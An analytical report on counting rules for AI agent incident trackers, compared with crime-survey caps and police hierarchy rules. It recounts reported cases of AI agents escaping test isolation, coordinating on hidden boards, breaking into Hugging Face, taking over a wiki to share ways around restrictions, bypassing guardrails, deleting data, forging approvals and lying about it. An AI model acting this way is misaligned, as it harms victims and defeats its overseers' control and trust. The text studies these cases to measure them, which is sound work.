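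The critics had already objected to this plan. Towers, Walby and Francis, in *Consultation on high frequency repeat victims in the Crime Survey*, said that capping produces biased estimates whatever the level of the cap. Walby, Francis and Phoenix (2026), in *Re-sexing violent crime*, later measured how much violence the current cap leaves out. The published effects are large for violence and small for crime as a whole:

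| Comparison | Effect on the estimates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No cap instead of a cap of five, 2011–12 | Violence by strangers up 20%, by domestic perpetrators up 70%, by acquaintances up 100% | Lancaster University (2015) |
| The 98th percentile instead of a cap of five, since 2001–02 | Violence up between 6.4% and 31.6%, depending on the year; all crime except fraud and computer misuse up 2.8% on average | ONS |
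| The 98th percentile instead of no cap | Violence against women down 39%, against men down 26%; serious domestic violence against women down 59%, against men down 5% | Walby and colleagues |

Capping reduces the figure for violence against women by 39%, so the uncapped figure is about 64% higher than the capped one (1 ÷ 0.61). The number of victims hardly changes under any of these rules.

A changing cap can also affect the trend. For violence without injury, the old method gave a 9% rise between the years ending March 2015 and March 2016, while the new method gave a 6% fall. Neither change was statistically significant. The results differed because the cap for violence dropped from 20 to 14. The ONS considers this an improvement, because the lower cap followed a real drop in repeated violence. But anyone comparing the two years needs to know that the cap changed too.

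### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some of them found a way to communicate, reached the internet and, with no human directing the attack, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, most agents then using the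 board had joined the attack, and the investigators estimated that roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board by that point were about it.

A tracker should record the number of agents separately for each failure. In this episode, about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised communication and about 700 in the intrusion. Some 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack, and Lemieux and Abouzeid describe agents that refused on ethical grounds to take part. It would therefore be misleading to treat the whole board as police treat people acting in concert, where everyone is counted as having committed every offence.

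The number of acts is even less certain. The 70,000 messages and files all broke the rule that agents should work alone, but many concerned other ways to cheat on the test, not the attack. Hugging Face's investigators used their own logs to count the individual steps of the intrusion. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists about 17,600 recovered actions. Under a rule like the one police use for property crime, thousands of these steps might count as a single operation.

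At least three parties were affected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a customer of the cloud company Modal whose application the agents took over. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the agents' final attack on OpenAI's systems, which lasted until 19 July, so editors who relied only on their report could easily miss that OpenAI was also a victim.

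Lemieux and Abouzeid count the intrusion as one incident by a coordinated group. Their table of incident types describes the agents as "collective" but has no column for the number of agents, so a group of three would look the same in it as a group of 700.

### The wiki incident

A few weeks earlier, another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a dormant, publicly editable German website for programmers. The agents were working on timed research tasks and used the site's pages to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), they made their first successful edit on 24 May 2026 and stopped on 22 June. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers from the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by agents.

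Other reports give different totals for the same incident. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, gives more than 15,000 edits, while SiliconANGLE's total of about 18,000 includes posts on other sites. These figures are compatible, but if a tracker printed only "15,000" or "18,000", readers could not tell whether the number covered one site or several.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the agents. The posts appeared under more than 3,700 names, but one agent could have used several names, and several agents could have shared one. The researchers who found the wiki had only the traces left on public pages, while Wijk and colleagues could study agents using OpenAI's transcripts.

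The number of affected parties kept growing after the first reports. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a high school teacher's chemistry wiki that agents edited almost 30 times, and text-sharing sites where they exchanged more than 100 messages about one task on cancer statistics. The next day, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) put the number at 14 or more, though much of the activity was unconfirmed and most sites had only a handful of posts.

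Counting each request to a website as an act would make the total almost meaningless. Nolan reports that agents visited one Vanderbilt University news address tens of thousands of times. Those visits alone would count as more acts than all the posts on DseWiki, even though the posts show much more clearly what the agents were doing.

The incident count itself can be wrong. The OECD's monitor, for example, has at least three entries that cover the wiki incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the takeover to spring 2024. Both dates are wrong, and software that looked for duplicates by date would probably treat the two entries as separate incidents.

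The third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the wiki incident with the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson said the two were unrelated, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website*. Merging all three entries to correct the total would mean the Hugging Face attack was no longer counted separately, unless it also had its own entry.

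### What each case adds to a total

| Unit | Hugging Face intrusion | Wiki incident |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 1 | 1 |
| Agent | About 700 attackers, or about 1,200 users of the message board | Unknown; more than 3,700 names |
| Act | About 17,600 recovered actions, or more than 70,000 messages and files | About 17,000 posts on DseWiki, or about 18,000 including other sites |
| Affected party | At least 3 | At least 13, counting DseWiki and 12 more sites |

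The two cases are equal when counted by incident, but other units change which one is larger. The Hugging Face intrusion is about four times as large if each message or post counts as an act, while the wiki incident affected more parties. None of these figures measures harm. Breaking into a company's production systems is more serious than posting on a chemistry wiki, so editors need a separate field for severity.

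### One record per agent

Creating one record per agent could let a single group of agents dominate a tracker, even though each of the 700 attackers did join the attack. METR's list had 44 incidents in June 2026, before the intrusion. If it added 700 records, 94% of the list would come from one week at one company. In the Agent Incident Registry, which had 487 records, the added records would make up 59% of the new total.

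The 700 extra records would also distort trends. The Loss of Control Observatory's total for July 2026 would be 1,006 instead of 306, more than six times the June figure of 158. August would then seem to show a large improvement unless another swarm appeared.

The mix of failures would also change. In METR's list, 25 of the 44 incidents (57%) involved both overreach and deception. If editors added the 700 attackers and recorded only overreach for each, that proportion would drop to 3%.

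The number of agents also depends on how many the developer happened to launch. Wijk and colleagues found that many more agents joined the message board after OpenAI started additional batches on 10 and 11 July. A smaller test might have produced the same intrusion with fewer agents. The 700 agents also encouraged and instructed each other, so their decisions were not independent, which affects any calculation of rates.

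### A cap

A cap would keep some of the difference between a single agent and a swarm without letting the swarm dominate the count. With the old English limit of five, the Hugging Face intrusion would add five to METR's list and make up about 10% of the new total. With the US limit of 10, it would make up about 19%.

But a cap of five would be arbitrary for AI agents, and a percentile wouldn't give a better one. Suppose every other incident in a tracker involved one agent. In METR's list with the intrusion added, 44 of 45 incidents, or 97.8%, would have one agent. That is just under 98%, so the 98th percentile would be 700 and the cap would remove nothing. In the registry, 487 of 488 incidents would have one agent, so the percentile would be 1 and the 700 agents would count as one. The ONS can use percentiles because it has a large sample in which repeated crime is fairly common.

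Applying the cap to each affected party, as the surveys do, distorts the count in a different way. With a limit of five acts, DseWiki and the chemistry wiki would each add five to the count, although one had about 17,000 posts and the other about 30.

The main lesson from the English survey is that a cap lowers the count most for acts that happen repeatedly. In that survey, it reduced the apparent share of violence against women. In an AI tracker, it would make swarms look smaller, and these may be the incidents that readers most need to know about. It would also favour developers that run thousands of agents in parallel over those whose agents fail one at a time.

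A moving average, the critics' alternative to a cap, suits AI trackers less well. Averaging over three or four years makes sense when a survey has decades of data. Most agent trackers have existed for less time than that, and agents change so quickly that a three-year average would combine very different systems.

### One record with quantities

The best default is one record per incident, with separate fields for the number of agents, acts and affected parties. This follows the NIBRS treatment of the 12 storage units. It keeps the incident total stable and lets readers calculate a capped total or a total per agent. Someone who has only a capped figure of five can't recover the original 700.

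The quantities are still essential, because without them the Hugging Face intrusion and the Replit deletion each appear as one incident, and a tracker could miss a change in how agents misbehave. Suppose there are 100 incidents in one year, each involving one agent. The next year there are 60, of which five involve 200 agents each and the other 55 involve one each. The number of incidents falls by 40%, but the number of misbehaving agents rises from 100 to 1,055.

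Each number needs a unit and a source. For the wiki incident, "17,000 posts on DseWiki, counted by outside researchers" is much more useful than "17,000 acts". Editors should leave the number of agents blank and record the 3,700 names in a separate field. They should also mark minimum figures as minimums, because the number of affected sites rose within days of the first reports, and OpenAI was still notifying affected parties in September.

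## Recording only the most serious failure or every failure

Editors who agree on the list of incidents can still get different figures for how common each failure is. Some record only the most serious failure in each incident, which produces a hierarchy count, the number of incidents in which a given failure was the most serious. Others record every failure and get a full count, the number of incidents in which a given failure occurred.

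US police recorded only the most serious offence in each incident for most of a century, before the FBI moved them to recording every offence. Statisticians have compared the two methods on millions of incidents.

### How the hierarchy rule worked

From 1930, police departments sent the FBI monthly totals for a short list of crimes under the Summary Reporting System (SRS). The totals didn't show which crimes happened together, so the FBI couldn't tell whether one murder and one robbery came from one incident or two. Under the hierarchy rule, each incident was counted on only one line of the form. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)* (2025) suggests that the rule probably came from the limits of paper records.

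The FBI ranked seven crimes: murder, rape, robbery, aggravated assault (a serious attack, often with a weapon), burglary, larceny (ordinary theft) and motor vehicle theft. Police counted arson and two human trafficking offences even when the same incident included other crimes. Most other crimes, such as fraud, vandalism and drug offences, were not in the crime totals because the SRS collected only arrest figures for them.

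The FBI's *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics* (2015) uses the example of an incident with a murder, a robbery and a car theft. In a slightly fuller version of that example, two robbers take money from a shop's owner and a customer, shoot the owner dead, and steal a car parked outside.

| Offence | SRS | NIBRS |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 1 | 1 |
| Robbery | 0 | 1 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 0 | 1 |
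| Total | 1 | 3 |

The robbers took money from two people, but NIBRS counts one robbery because they did so in a single operation. If they had killed the customer too, the SRS would show two murders, and NIBRS would show two murders, a robbery and a car theft. The hierarchy rule therefore limited police to one type of offence per incident, but for violent crimes they still counted every victim of that type.

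Under the SRS, national figures could also include the loss from a crime without counting the crime itself. In another FBI example, one man robs a woman in a park at gunpoint and a second man rapes her. Police would count only the rape, but they would still report the value of the stolen property on a separate form.

### Why the FBI retired the SRS

By the late 1970s, the FBI and police forces wanted more detail than monthly totals gave. The SRS couldn't show the relationship between a victim and an offender, for instance, so researchers couldn't use it to study domestic violence. The FBI began collecting NIBRS data in 1991. Each incident had its own record, which could list up to ten offences.

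Until 2003 the FBI added the ranked crimes together into a Crime Index, which gave a murder and a burglary equal weight. Police kept only the most serious crime in each incident, but its severity did not affect how much it added to the index.

Many police departments were slow to switch. New software was expensive, with estimates of $130,000 to $200,000 for one South Carolina town of about 27,000 people. Some police chiefs also feared that the new totals would look like a rise in crime and that the public would blame them.

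In 2016 the FBI announced that from 1 January 2021 it would accept only NIBRS data. Too few departments were ready, so it accepted SRS data again for 2022 and 2023, and apparently for 2024 as well. According to the Congressional Research Service, 73.2% of agencies reported through NIBRS in 2023 and 12% still used the SRS; the rest sent no data.

### What happened to the US totals

*Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics* (Rantala, 2000), a study for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, tested whether the police chiefs were right to worry. It used data from 1,131 agencies in nine states between 1991 and 1996. Each of its 4,068 cases was one agency's complete data for one year.

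The FBI supplied each agency's NIBRS counts and used a computer program to apply the hierarchy rule to the same records. Both sets of figures therefore described exactly the same crimes, and any difference came from the counting rules. Rantala expressed it as a percentage of the SRS rate:

100 × (NIBRS rate − SRS rate) / SRS rate

This design is much better than comparing one year's SRS figures with the next year's NIBRS figures, because crime itself could change between the two years. But it can't detect mistakes officers made when filling in real SRS forms. The sample also left out big cities, since no agency in it served more than 250,000 people.

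The FBI later made similar comparisons for 2014 and 2019, the latter in *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics, 2019*. The table shows how much the figure for each crime changes with the switch from SRS to NIBRS rules.

| Offence | Rantala, 1991–96 | FBI, 2014 | FBI, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rape | Up about 1% | Up less than 0.1% | Up 2.2% |
| Robbery | Up about 1% | Up 0.6% | Up 0.6% |
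| Aggravated assault | Up about 1% | Up 0.6% | Up 1.2% |
| Burglary | Down 0.5% | Up 1.0% | Down 2.2% |
| Larceny | Up 3.4% | Up 2.6% | Up 3.5% |
| Motor vehicle theft | Up 4.5% | Up 2.7% | Up 4.5% |
| All seven | Up 2% | Up 2.1% | Up 2.4% (calculated from the FBI's counts) |

Burglary fell in two of the columns because of the NIBRS rule for storage units. The FBI's 2014 analysis did not apply that rule, so its figure shows only the effect of removing the hierarchy.

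The 2019 figure for rape is probably wrong. Only murder ranks above rape, so the FBI attributes the 1,384 rapes missing from the SRS count to incidents that also involved a murder. That would be about one such rape for every five murders. In 2014 there were 12 such rapes and 3,650 murders, or about one for every 300. Something else in the conversion may have removed most of the 1,384.

The difference also varies between places, which the averages don't show. In 39% of Rantala's cases the overall crime rate didn't change, and in 90% the difference was 5.5% or less. The percentage difference can be much larger in small towns. If a town has two robberies in a year and one of them accompanies a murder, the SRS counts one robbery and NIBRS counts two, which is a 100% increase. Rantala advised such places to publish the actual numbers.

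The Congressional Research Service concludes from these studies that the switch doesn't significantly change national crime rates, though it may noticeably change rates in areas with little crime. It also cites two comparisons that complicate this conclusion. Baltimore's police counted their 2024 data both ways and found 4.7% more burglaries under NIBRS, whereas Rantala had found slightly fewer. Susan Parker's 2022 study of gun violence found that the SRS might miss a substantial number of firearm assaults, but concluded that the hierarchy rule was not the main cause.

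### Why the lesser crimes changed most

The hierarchy rule leaves a crime out of the count only when a more serious one happens in the same incident. Nothing outranks murder, so the rule can't lower its count. Only murder, rape and robbery outrank aggravated assault, and they are much less common than theft. Larceny and vehicle theft rank lowest, so almost any other listed crime in the same incident can cause them to be left out.

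Rantala checked this with the individual incident records for 1996, using only incidents with one victim and one offender. The rule would have hidden 152 of 36,110 aggravated assaults (0.4%) and 990 of 40,667 vehicle thefts (2.4%).

The result for vehicle theft depends heavily on the ranking. Rantala placed it above larceny, as the FBI's 1984 handbook did for incidents with both, but some agencies ranked larceny first, as do the FBI's 2014 and 2019 analyses. In the 1996 records, 2,106 vehicle thefts happened alongside at least one other ranked crime. If vehicle theft had ranked last, below larceny, the rule would have hidden all 2,106, or 5.2%, more than twice as many as under Rantala's ranking.

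Much of the increase in larceny came from a recording error. Burglary normally includes the theft, so police should not record a separate larceny. Some state laws define burglary only as breaking in, and police in those states also recorded the theft. Three of the nine states accounted for 80% of the burglary and larceny pairs, and their larceny rates rose by 19.1% on average.

In the 1996 records, 9,601 incidents combined larceny with another ranked crime. Counting the larcenies in these incidents raised the larceny total by 2.6%. More than 8,200 of the incidents were burglary and larceny pairs, most of which Rantala considered mistakes. If all of these were mistakes, the true increase was only about 0.4%. So while a hierarchy count can miss failures, a full count can include too many by separately counting failures that were part of something already recorded.

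### Why the US change looks so small

The 2% increase applies only to the seven ranked crimes. In 2014, 10.6% of all NIBRS incidents had more than one offence, but the hierarchy rule affected just 1.1%. This is probably because most of the other multiple-offence incidents included a crime outside the ranking, such as vandalism or a drug offence.

The difference is larger if every offence is counted. In 2019, 88.4% of incidents had a single offence, 10.3% had two, and the remaining 1.3% or so had between three and nine, below the limit of ten. By the FBI's figures, those 6.57 million incidents contained about 7.44 million offences, so there were 13% more offences than incidents.

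The 13% figure is a better comparison than the 2% figure for an AI tracker meant to list every kind of failure. Both are low because nearly nine in ten US incidents involved only one offence.

### A larger change in England and Wales

The Home Office, which sets the counting rules for police in England and Wales, has changed them at times to record more of the crimes in a victim's report and at other times to record fewer. Under one version of its "principal crime rule", police recorded stalking, harassment or coercive control in addition to the most serious other crime that the victim reported. Devon and Cornwall Police describe this rule and note that recording of these crimes increased.

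Nationally, police recorded 2,885 stalking offences in the year ending March 2015 and 129,076 in the year ending March 2024, about 45 times as many. According to the ONS (2024), the crime survey showed little change in stalking over the decade. The ONS attributes the rise in police figures to changes in the counting rules, better recording and victims' greater willingness to come forward. Crest Advisory, a consultancy, considers the counting rules the main cause of the rise in recorded stalking and harassment. Neither says how much of the increase came from letting police record a second crime.

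In June 2023 the Home Office moved back towards a hierarchy by telling police forces to record only the most serious crime when a victim makes a report. Most forces had been recording up to two. The Domestic Abuse Commissioner's *Nearly eighteen thousand domestic abuse crimes missing from statistics* points out that the change affects how police count crimes, not which crimes they investigate.

The Domestic Abuse Commissioner's *Home Office Counting Rules* (2024) reports that recorded domestic abuse then fell by 8%, with 17,600 fewer crimes in October to December 2023 than in April to June. The hierarchy may explain only part of this fall. The Home Office also let police stop counting some abusive messages and public order offences, and gave more officers the power to cancel a record. The two quarters could also have differed for seasonal reasons.

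Still, there are good reasons to expect a larger effect here than in the United States. Domestic abuse is rarely a single event, and victims typically report several crimes together. A hierarchy also leaves out more crimes when it applies to a wider set of offences, and the English rule applied to everything in a victim's report, which could include months of abuse, while the US rule applied to offences at one time and place.

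### Whether agents would show a small change or a large one

How much the choice of rule affects an AI tracker depends mainly on what share of its incidents contain more than one failure. If the share is 5%, the choice hardly matters, but if it is 60%, the two rules will give very different pictures of what agents do wrong.

No tracker appears to have published this share for a representative set of agent incidents. The closest figure comes from METR, which found both overreach and deception in 25 of 44 cases. But METR chose many of its cases because they were interesting, and an agent that breaks a rule and then lies about it is more interesting than one that only breaks the rule. The share among all misbehaving agents could therefore be much lower.

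The list can still show how much a hierarchy might remove. If METR kept only one failure per case and ranked overreach above deception, all 25 mixed cases would disappear from the deception count. At most 19 cases would remain, so the count would fall by at least 57%. By comparison, the FBI's hierarchy rule removed about 4% of vehicle thefts from its 2019 data, and no other crime lost a larger share.

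An agent's failures may also be more closely connected to each other than most crimes are. An agent that can't finish its task may get around a restriction, invent a result when that fails, and then hide what it did. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a case in which Claude wrote a fake instruction approving the deployment of a website. It used that instruction to deploy the site, deleting files in the process, and then covered this up by telling the user that the approval had come from them.

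A tracker that keeps later concealment in the same record as the original act will have more compound incidents than one that opens a new record for it. If both recorded only the most serious failure in each incident, the first would leave out more of the lies. A tracker that defines incidents broadly therefore has a stronger reason to record every failure in them.

### Hierarchies in AI trackers

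Several AI trackers have something similar to a hierarchy rule, though they don't generally use the term. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to assign each incident one of seven risk domains and one of 24 subdomains. If an incident fits two domains, the model has to pick one. Unlike the police, it has no fixed ranking to follow, so two similar incidents could end up in different domains depending on which failure the model gives more weight.

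The tracker also gives each incident a single risk level under the EU's AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable. The two expert reviewers in MIT's ten-incident test agreed more closely on this level (0.56) than on severity (0.31). With the original instructions, four of the eight language models in the test agreed with the reviewers' final decisions less than chance would predict. With better instructions, the best model reached the human level of agreement. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that using a single grade does not necessarily make grading simple or objective.

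The tracker's ten harm ratings avoid part of the problem, because an incident can score highly for more than one type of harm. But they cover only the harm, not the agent's behaviour, so readers can't tell from them whether an agent lied.

The Loss of Control Observatory uses a single score from 0 to 9 to reflect both the evidence and the seriousness of the behaviour. A post needs clear evidence of "misalignment and/or covertness" to score 5, the threshold for an incident. Covertness means that the system hid its actions, aims or abilities.

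A score of 7 requires strong evidence and behaviour that shows either significant misalignment or notable covertness. A post can score an 8 by showing "evidence of *both* misalignment and covertness", greater severity, or clearer signs of strategy. A compound incident may therefore score higher because it is compound, but readers can't tell this from the score, because an 8 could also mean one very serious failure.

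The Observatory collects the missing information, because the scoring model also rates misalignment and covertness separately, each from none to very high, and grades harm. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues base their main totals on the single score. If the Observatory published a table of the two separate ratings, readers could count how many of the 698 incidents involved both, which would give a much better estimate of the compound share.

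Merging posts would complicate such a table by introducing another hierarchy. When several posts describe one incident, the Observatory usually represents it with the highest-scoring post. If one post scores 6 for a deleted database and another scores 5 for the agent's lie about it, the first would represent the incident, and its covertness rating could be "none". The Observatory would do better to take the highest misalignment rating and the highest covertness rating from all the posts about an incident.

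A smaller problem is that the scoring instructions describe seven levels of harm, from none to catastrophic, but the model's answer form allows only five, leaving out "very low" and "catastrophic". The model also gives only one harm grade for the whole post, so a reader can't tell whether the harm came from the deletion or the lie.

### Arguments for keeping only the worst failure

The most practical argument for recording only the most serious failure is that it saves time. England's National Police Chiefs' Council estimated that simpler crime recording could save 443,000 officer hours. A small team of volunteer editors might have similar reasons to choose one label for each episode.

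The extra work of recording every failure matters less when language models do the labelling. The Observatory's model already returns its separate ratings in the same answer as the overall score, so recording them adds almost no work. People still have to check the labels, and checking three takes longer than checking one. But an editor has to identify all the failures anyway to decide which is worst, so recording only that one just saves the work of writing down the others.

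Recording only the most serious failure can also make trackers easier to compare. Two editors may disagree about whether the Replit case contains three failures or four and still agree that the deletion was the worst. The three US states that added larcenies to burglaries show how different recording practices can distort a full count. Rantala found that NIBRS was more prone than the SRS to this kind of inconsistency.

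Single grades can also be fairly consistent. When two experts scored 52 posts on the Observatory's 0 to 9 scale, their agreement was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77. These results support using the overall score to sort posts, but even a consistent score leaves out details.

Shared definitions are a better way to reduce inconsistency than recording only the most serious failure. After 1996 the FBI began returning records with combinations of offences that its rules didn't allow. The checks weren't perfect, because they accepted burglary and larceny together in case the theft was a separate offence. An AI tracker could make similar checks and ask editors to explain unusual combinations.

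The police chiefs' fear of inflated totals also applies to AI. If a tracker switches from one label per incident to several and publishes the number of labels as its headline figure, agents will seem to have suddenly become worse. A developer that discloses every failure could also look worse than one that discloses only the most serious one in each incident.

A tracker should keep the number of incidents as its headline figure, because that number is the same whether each record has one failure or five. If it changes its rules, it should also count at least one year of the same records under both the old and new rules, as Baltimore's police did, so that readers can see how much of any rise comes from the change.

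### Arguments for recording every failure

The main problem with a hierarchy is that it can hide a trend. Suppose a tracker has 100 incidents in each of two years and ranks destroying data above deception.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction only | 50 | 20 |
| Deception only | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 30 | 60 |
| Hierarchy count for destruction | 80 | 80 |
| Hierarchy count for deception | 20 | 20 |
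| Full count for destruction | 80 | 80 |
| Full count for deception | 50 | 80 |

The hierarchy counts don't change, but the full count shows that agents deceived someone in 80 incidents in the second year, up from 50. A hierarchy would therefore miss an increase in agents lying about the damage they cause, which would be one of the most important things a tracker could find.

When failures often occur together, any ranking will undercount lower-ranked failures. If the tracker ranked deception first, the hierarchy count for deception would correctly rise from 50 to 80, but the count for destruction would fall from 50 to 20, even though agents destroyed data in 80 incidents each year.

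A better compromise would be to copy the exceptions in the police rules. US police always counted arson, and English police at one time recorded stalking as well as the most serious other crime. A tracker could likewise record the worst failure and any deception as well. In the example, this would give the correct counts for both. It would still omit the invented data in an incident where an agent deleted a database, fabricated replacements and lied. This compromise makes sense for trackers that can't record everything and whose readers care most about deception.

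The ranking is also a value judgement. Most people agree that murder is worse than theft, but it's less clear whether deleting a database is worse than lying about it. The user who lost the data might consider the deletion worse, while a safety researcher might be more concerned about the lie, because a backup can restore the data but a model that hides its mistakes is harder to supervise. Even the police didn't always agree on the order, as the disagreement over larceny and vehicle theft shows.

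The case for publishing a severity ranking doesn't justify deleting the less serious failures. Defenders of hierarchies can fairly point out that other ways of summarising severity also involve value judgements. A published ranking at least lets people see and criticise the choice, while a model that picks one risk domain may give no clear reason for it.

### Recording everything and ranking it later

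If editors record every failure, software can quickly rank them afterwards and count only the most serious one in each episode. The FBI did this when it needed to compare NIBRS data with older years. Editors who record only the worst failure would have to go back to the original evidence to get the full count later.

Recording every failure also lets readers rank the failures by their own priorities instead of accepting the tracker's ranking. An insurer could put financial loss first, while a safety researcher using the same records could put deception first.

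This approach still depends on accurate records and correct software. In the FBI's 2019 analysis, for example, a conversion produced a figure of 1,384 rapes, which makes little sense. Trackers should publish the ranking and the code with any hierarchy count, and check a few of the failures that the ranking removes.

Most of the computer systems used by English police forces can't easily add more crimes below the principal one or link separate records automatically, according to the Domestic Abuse Commissioner. A tracker whose database has space for only one failure per episode would have the same trouble if its editors later wanted to record more. The database should therefore have room for several failures, even if the editors start by recording only the worst.

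## Separating the failures in an incident and filling in the record

A tracker that records every failure avoids the undercounting that a hierarchy causes, but its editors can easily count one act twice. Suppose an agent deletes a database during a code freeze. It has disobeyed an instruction and destroyed data, so an editor could record two failures for a single command. Police in three US states inflated their larceny figures in a similar way, by recording a theft with each burglary.

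### How police avoid counting a crime twice

Under the FBI's NIBRS rules, police record an offence only if it is a distinct crime and not just part of another one. Every robbery includes some kind of assault, because the robber uses or threatens force. The assault is a lesser included offence, meaning an element of the other crime, so police record only the robbery. By the same reasoning, the theft doesn't count separately, because taking property, or trying to, is also an element of robbery. But if the robber also rapes the victim, police record both crimes, because robbery doesn't have to involve rape.

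The rule covers only offences against the same victim. If a robber takes one customer's wallet and beats up another customer without stealing anything from them, the beating isn't part of the robbery and police can record both. A bank robber who hits a teller with a gun commits an assault as well as a robbery, possibly because the money was stolen from the bank rather than the teller.

Two offences are mutually exclusive if, by definition, they can't both happen to the same victim. An assault is aggravated if the attacker uses or displays a weapon or the victim suffers a severe injury. Otherwise it is simple, so one attack on one person can't be both. Police usually choose between the two by looking at the weapon and the injury, and need to consider the attacker's intent in only a limited number of cases.

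Under the rules on burglary, police use a separate field of the burglary record to show whether the burglar forced a door or window, entering "force" or "no force", rather than recording a second offence. They record a broken door as property damage only if they consider the damage substantial.

### Applying the rules to agents

A tracker can use a similar test and treat two labels as one failure if they concern the same act and the definition of one requires the other. In the Replit case, breaking the code freeze was part of the unauthorised deletion, because a deletion is unauthorised only if it breaks an instruction or a restriction. The invented data and the false statement about recovery are separate failures, because an agent can produce either without the other. This supports counting three failures in the case.

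Bypassing a technical guardrail is harder to classify. Shaffer Shane and colleagues observed coding agents that bypassed guardrails against deleting files and deleted important ones. An agent can also delete files without permission when there is no guardrail, so the bypass isn't strictly an element of the deletion.

But if editors counted every bypass separately, the same deletion would be one failure on an unprotected system and two on a protected one. A company's agents could then look worse after it added guardrails, even if they deleted no more files than before. Editors can instead record the bypass as the method, as police do with forced entry, because it still matters that the agent got past a barrier and didn't just fail to notice a rule. They should count the bypass as a separate failure only if it does lasting harm of its own, such as leaving a system's permission checks switched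 off.

A lie told after a deletion is a separate failure because an agent can delete something without lying about it. For example, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Replit's agent as admitting, "I deleted the entire database without permission". The agent later made a false statement about whether Lemkin could recover the data.

When a failure consists of deceiving someone, the lie is not a separate failure. Fabricating figures, for example, means presenting made-up figures as real. An agent that makes up sample figures and labels them as made up has done nothing wrong. An editor who recorded both "fabrication" and "deception" for the same figures would therefore count one act twice.

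| What the agent did | Failures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a database during a code freeze | 1 | Breaking the freeze made the deletion unauthorised |
| Deleted files with a script after a guardrail blocked the delete command | 1 | The bypass was the method of deletion |
| Turned off all permission checks, deleted files and left the checks off | 2 | The system stayed unprotected after the deletion |
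| Deleted files and then claimed they had never existed | 2 | Deleting files doesn't require lying about them |
| Made up figures and presented them as real | 1 | Presenting them as real made them a fabrication |
| Made up figures and named a false source when the user asked about them later | 2 | The later answer was a new act of deception |

This approach could make deception look rarer than it is, because fabrications would no longer be labelled as deception. NIBRS avoids a similar problem by grouping offences into wider categories. Its 2015 manual lists 52 offences in 24 categories, and the assault category contains aggravated assault, simple assault and intimidation. A tracker could likewise group fabricated data and false statements under deception. It could then count the incidents that involved any kind of deception, counting each incident once.

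Some labels for AI incidents are mutually exclusive, and editors often don't know which one applies. A false statement can't be both a lie and an honest mistake, for instance, and a deletion can't be both deliberate and accidental. The police approach to assault suggests using labels based on visible facts wherever possible. For the Replit incident, an editor can record "false statement about recovery" without deciding what the agent knew, and note in another field that nobody has shown whether the statement was deliberate.

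### Causes, behaviours and harms

Editors can also double-count by combining labels from different taxonomies. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug and bypassed the two-person sign-off that Amazon required for changes to live systems. A cloud service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. The inherited access was a cause, the unapproved change was the agent's behaviour and the outage was the harm. A tracker that added up these three labels would show three failures, although the agent made one unauthorised change.

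Most AI taxonomies concentrate on one of these:

| Taxonomy | What it mainly classifies | Examples of labels |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Technical causes, along with the system's goals and methods | Distributional bias, limited training data |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Causes | The stage of the system's life at which the harm arose; whether it was intentional |
| CSET | Harms | Unequal treatment by race, sex or disability |
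| MIT domain taxonomy | Harms and other risks | Discrimination and toxicity, malicious actors |
| The Observatory's table | Behaviours | Strategic misalignment, sandbagging (hiding abilities) |

*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, applies the goals, methods and failures (GMF) taxonomy to a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, and Facebook's software translated it as "attack them". The labels for technical causes include distributional bias and limited training data, although there was only one mistranslation and one arrest.

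Causes are also less certain than the other facts. Pittaras and McGregor label each cause as "known" or "potential", since public reports rarely contain enough technical detail to confirm it. When they had covered about 12% of the AI Incident Database, roughly half the labels were "known" and half "potential". Adding causes to a list of observed behaviours would therefore mix many educated guesses with things people saw happen.

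CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a definition of AI harm that accompanies the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. It requires four elements: an entity, a harmful event or issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Not every incident in the database meets this definition. The charts show 43 incidents of unequal treatment by race, for example, but only 37 under this definition. An agent can also misbehave without harming anyone, in which case a behaviour taxonomy would label the behaviour but a harm taxonomy might not.

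MIT's domain taxonomy mixes harms with other kinds of category. Discrimination is a harm, "malicious actors" describes who was responsible, and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" describes a type of problem. An agent that discriminated against job applicants because of a technical fault could therefore fit two domains, but MIT allows only one per incident.

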